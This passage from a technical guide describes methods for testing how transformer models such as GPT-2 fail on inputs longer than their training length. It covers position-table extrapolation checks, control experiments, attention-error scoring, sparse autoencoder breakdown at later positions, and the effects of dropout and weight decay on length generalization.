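The length at which a model fails also depends on how failure is defined. The majority model that counts each a as 0.99 of a b can make its first error at 201 tokens, on strings with 101 a's and 100 b's. Only about 6% of random strings of that length have this composition, and accuracy on random strings stays above 90% until about 2,200 tokens, so defining failure as accuracy below 90% would put it there instead. Constructing the critical strings is a more reliable test for the earliest error than waiting for random sampling to produce them.

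### Hiding half of the position table

GPT-2 allows a rehearsal with a known answer. The analyst pretends that the table ends at row 512, infers rows 513 to 1,023 with one of the methods for adding rows, and compares them with the real ones. (Row 1,024 is useless as a target because it received no training.)

Checking against longer inputs is a demanding test for a fitted curve. Without the irregular first 100 rows, the analyst has only 412 to fit, which cover about 0.8 of a turn if the main rotation has a period of 500 positions.

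The share of variance explained is a poor measure for this comparison. A prediction that got the helix exactly right and omitted everything else would still score about 0.9, even if some heads depend on what it omitted. A more informative test is to calculate each head's position scores from the predicted rows and from the real ones, then compare the resulting attention.

The analyst can then put the predicted rows into GPT-2 and run it on texts of 1,023 tokens. The original model gives the correct attention and output at every position. Because of the causal mask, both versions must give identical results at the first 512 positions, so comparing them there is a check on the code.

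Passing this test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training adjusted all the rows together. Late queries attend to early keys, so errors at position 900 also changed rows 1 to 512 and the query-key matrices. The first half of the table may therefore suit the second half in ways that a table trained only on shorter inputs would not.

A stricter test uses a model whose training inputs never exceeded 512 tokens. It has no real later rows to compare with, so the analyst must judge the prediction by the model's attention and output on long inputs. A second model trained at the full length can show what was achievable. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* similarly compares a model trained on 128 tokens with one trained on 64, whose position numbers had gaps so that it also encountered later ones. The model trained on 64 tokens predicted text better with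 128 tokens of context than with 64, so it used the additional text.

### Controls for the long run

A useful prediction should do better than the assumption that accuracy stays the same as inputs get longer. Suppose an analyst predicts 97% accuracy at 150 tokens and the model reaches 96%. If the model's accuracy at the trained lengths was 98%, someone who had never looked at the weights could have guessed 98% and come almost as close. The test should therefore include models that fail at longer lengths. For a model with untrained rows, a harder baseline to beat assumes that the model works at trained positions and guesses at the rest. This baseline nearly matched the accuracies that Singh and colleagues measured.

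Another control keeps the length fixed and moves the input along the table. If a 50-token input fails when it occupies rows 600 to 649, the error doesn't require a long input. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* reports this experiment for RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT, using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and scoring each model by which sentence in a pair it assigned the higher probability. All the models except RoBERTa did much worse when the sentences started further along the table. In GPT-2, over 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity at an offset of zero. GPT-2 is therefore sensitive to absolute position even on short inputs, although the heads discussed earlier kept similar attention patterns along the table.

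The first token complicates this control. Performance improved markedly when the researchers left an initial special token at the first position and shifted only the rest, and improved again when they put an end-of-sentence token before the sentence. The attention sink is a likely reason in GPT-2. The sink nearly disappeared when Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first row, so shifting the whole input probably removes the sink as well as changing the offset. Models trained with random offsets don't need the first token kept in place.

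Even with the first token in place, a shifted short input is unusual for GPT-2, because a token at row 600 normally has 599 tokens before it. If the model fails on the shifted input, the cause could be the missing context rather than the row itself.

The third control replaces the predicted rows with random vectors of the same norm. The norms have to match because they affect LayerNorm's divisor. If the model does equally well with random rows, it hardly used the rows, and the test provides no evidence about how well the analyst inferred them.

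Random rows can also do badly merely because they interfere with content. GPT-2's position table uses roughly 30 directions, and about 96% of a random vector's squared norm falls outside them, where it causes this interference. Shuffling the predicted rows avoids the problem, since each row is still plausible but is in the wrong place.

### Scoring attention and output separately

For a query at position $i$, let $\hat a_{ij}$ be the predicted attention and $a_{ij}$ the actual attention. A simple measure of the error is

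$$E_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \leq i}\lvert \hat a_{ij} - a_{ij} \rvert$$

$E_i$ is the share of attention that went to the wrong keys, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. If an analyst expects 0.97 of the attention to go to the previous token, but that share is split equally between the previous token and the one 51 places back because the position score repeats, $E_i$ is about 0.49.

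The analyst should compare the model's output with the predicted output, not with the correct answer. An analyst who predicts that a model will copy a particular wrong token is right if the model copies that token.

*Extrapolation by Association* compares how a model performs two related tasks by looking at its attention weights and the importance of each head. It measures a head's importance by how much accuracy drops when the head's average output replaces its actual output. On arithmetic tasks, attention weights and head importance both became more similar as the model extrapolated better, but on string tasks only head importance did. Similar attention therefore doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because the value matrices and MLPs determine what the model does with the attended tokens.

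If the attention matches the prediction but the output doesn't, the parts of the model between the attention and the output are the ones to examine next. If the output is right even though the attention doesn't match the prediction, the head may not matter for the task. Replacing the head's output with an average on the same long inputs would test this.

### Diagnosing a failure

When a long run fails, the pattern of errors suggests where to look:

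| Symptom | Likely cause | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse at the table's end, or where training stopped | Added or untrained rows | Run a short input on the same rows and check whether it fails too |
| Gradual decline | Attention spreads over more keys | Multiply the scores by $\log n/\log N$ and check whether accuracy recovers |
| Errors that recur at regular distances | The position score repeats | Calculate the score at those distances, then move the competing token by one place |
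| Errors only at some offsets | Position scores change along the table, or some rows are poorly trained | Plot the scores at each distance against query position |

In the two-layer model of Singh and colleagues, average accuracy seemed to decline gradually with input length only because longer inputs contained more untrained positions. The analyst should therefore plot accuracy by position as well as by input length.

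A decline can also be gradual because errors in the added rows accumulate. Rescaling the attention wouldn't repair that, but better rows would.

### A tool that failed before the model did

Tools for interpreting a model can have their own training length. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. One public set for GPT-2 small, which has an autoencoder with about 25,000 features for the input to each layer, was trained on texts only 128 tokens long.

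Within 128 tokens, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.3 to at most 3.6 when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced its activations. On texts of unrestricted length, the loss was 6.45 with the reconstruction after the first layer and 4.38 with the one after the seventh. A rise from 3.3 to 6.45 means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell about 23-fold. The difference first looked like a failed replication, until the researchers realized that they had evaluated the same autoencoders on texts of different lengths.

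The cause is easiest to find at layer 0, where each activation is a token embedding plus a row of the position table. Only about 50 of the autoencoder's 24,576 features there represent position, and most of these respond to a range of neighbouring positions. After position 128, the reconstruction error was larger than that of a random vector of similar norm.

The autoencoder has no features for the later rows, so it can't reconstruct them. Those rows also activate features for earlier positions or unrelated tokens. For example, one feature that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responded to the token "leep" late in a text. These features add directions that were not in the original activation, which explains how the reconstruction can be worse than a random guess.

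This explanation is less certain for the errors in later layers. Activations there are about ten times as large as at layer 0, so the rows make up only a small part of them. The later autoencoders also failed less abruptly, and the last one remained fairly accurate up to about 200 tokens. Measurements at positions 64, 128 and 256 alone had not shown this.

The choice of test inputs changed which autoencoders looked best. On a benchmark with fairly short passages, reconstructions did little damage in early layers and more in late layers. On the Children's Book Test, whose questions come with 20 sentences of context, GPT-2 small answered 41.9% correctly. Reconstructions in early layers reduced its accuracy to about zero, while those in later layers preserved about two-thirds of it.

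An autoencoder for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, did not break down past 128 tokens. Its training also included shorter texts, so the encoding may not be the only reason. The autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), including one for GPT-2 small, used contexts of 64 tokens, so they would need a similar check before use at later positions.

Such a check should measure the error at each position, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) does for autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. In a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, reconstruction error rose quickly over the first few tokens. It was nearly flat after 100 tokens for attention outputs and levelled off more slowly for the residual stream. Some increase with position is therefore normal, so only a departure from the earlier trend suggests a failure.

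Variance explained can hide the problem here too. The autoencoder that raised GPT-2's loss to 6.45 still explained 95% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how a few extremely large activations can produce such misleading scores. If one direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is larger than the reported error by a factor of about

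$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In the middle of GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97, so the factor is about 33. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They did not study longer inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to any comparison of predicted and actual activations, so one should score the dominant direction separately from the rest.

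### Training differences that short inputs don't reveal

Even a sound check of a model may not apply after further training. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained 400-million-parameter models on inputs of about 2,000 tokens and tested them at two to four times that length throughout training. With weight decay, performance on the long inputs peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and the score on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, was 55% higher, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its maximum.

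They also continued training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on inputs of about 4,000 tokens (4K). Some versions used dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Every version below found a planted fact in a 4K text 100% of the time:

| Continued training | RULER at 4K | RULER at 8K | Planted fact found at 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0% |
| No weight decay or dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0% |
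| Dropout before normalization | 76.1 | 22.5 | 82.2% |
| Dropout after normalization | 74.1 | 50.6 | 100% |
| Dropout after normalization, adjusted to preserve variance | 77.8 | 54.3 | 100% |

The versions that scored best on RULER at 4K scored worst at 8K. Weight decay made no difference here, perhaps because the continued training was brief or because the original model already failed at 8K.

The position of dropout matters because normalization rescales its input. If dropout comes before normalization, the average input to the next linear layer is smaller in training than in use. The difference is about 6% when the dropout rate is 0.2 and dropout applies to a part of the vector that contributes half of its mean square. Vasylenko and colleagues think this explains why Zhou and colleagues found that dropout severely harmed extrapolation on addition problems.

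None of these models has a learned position table, so the effect of training duration on models with one is still untested. The SmolLM3 versions combined layers that had no position encoding with rotary layers that attended only to the last 4K tokens, so no rotary head compared tokens at an untrained distance. Two versions still collapsed at 8K. A sudden failure just past the training length therefore doesn't prove that a missing or untrained position vector is responsible, which limits what the diagnosis table can establish.

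An analyst who finds one cause of a decline on longer inputs may not have found them all. Vasylenko and colleagues trained further versions of their model on 8K inputs and tested how well they learned from many examples in the prompt. At 256K tokens, the version with variance-preserving dropout scored 68.4, and adding length-dependent attention scaling raised this to 76.6, which suggests that dropout and scaling repair different problems.

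The other tasks in the training data can also affect how a model handles longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, small rotary models that learned only reversed addition, on numbers of up to 16 digits, failed on longer ones. When the models also learned to add digits without carrying and to mark where carries occur, both on numbers of up to 32 digits, in some runs they could do full addition well beyond 16 digits. A control task with the same format, in which the model only copied the first number, produced no such transfer, so longer inputs alone were not enough.

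A length can be new for one task even though the model was trained on that length in another. Someone who knew only the addition data would therefore misjudge which positions and distances training had covered. The record of training lengths should include every task, and whoever makes the prediction should consider whether the tasks share attention heads.

More training can also improve extrapolation. The same researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, taken between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of pretraining, on addition and maze problems. Later checkpoints generalized better to longer inputs. This doesn't contradict Vasylenko and colleagues, who tested long inputs during pretraining, but it means an analyst can't tell from the number of training steps whether extrapolation has improved or deteriorated.

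Fine-tuning can introduce a dependence on offset too. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* reports that models fine-tuned at one offset did worse on average when tested at another.

Each checkpoint needs to be tested separately, because in the addition experiments accuracy beyond 16 digits fluctuated widely during a single training run, while accuracy on shorter numbers stayed high. After any further training, the analyst should recalculate the position scores and margins, write down a new prediction and repeat at least a few runs on long inputs with the controls, even if results on short inputs haven't changed.
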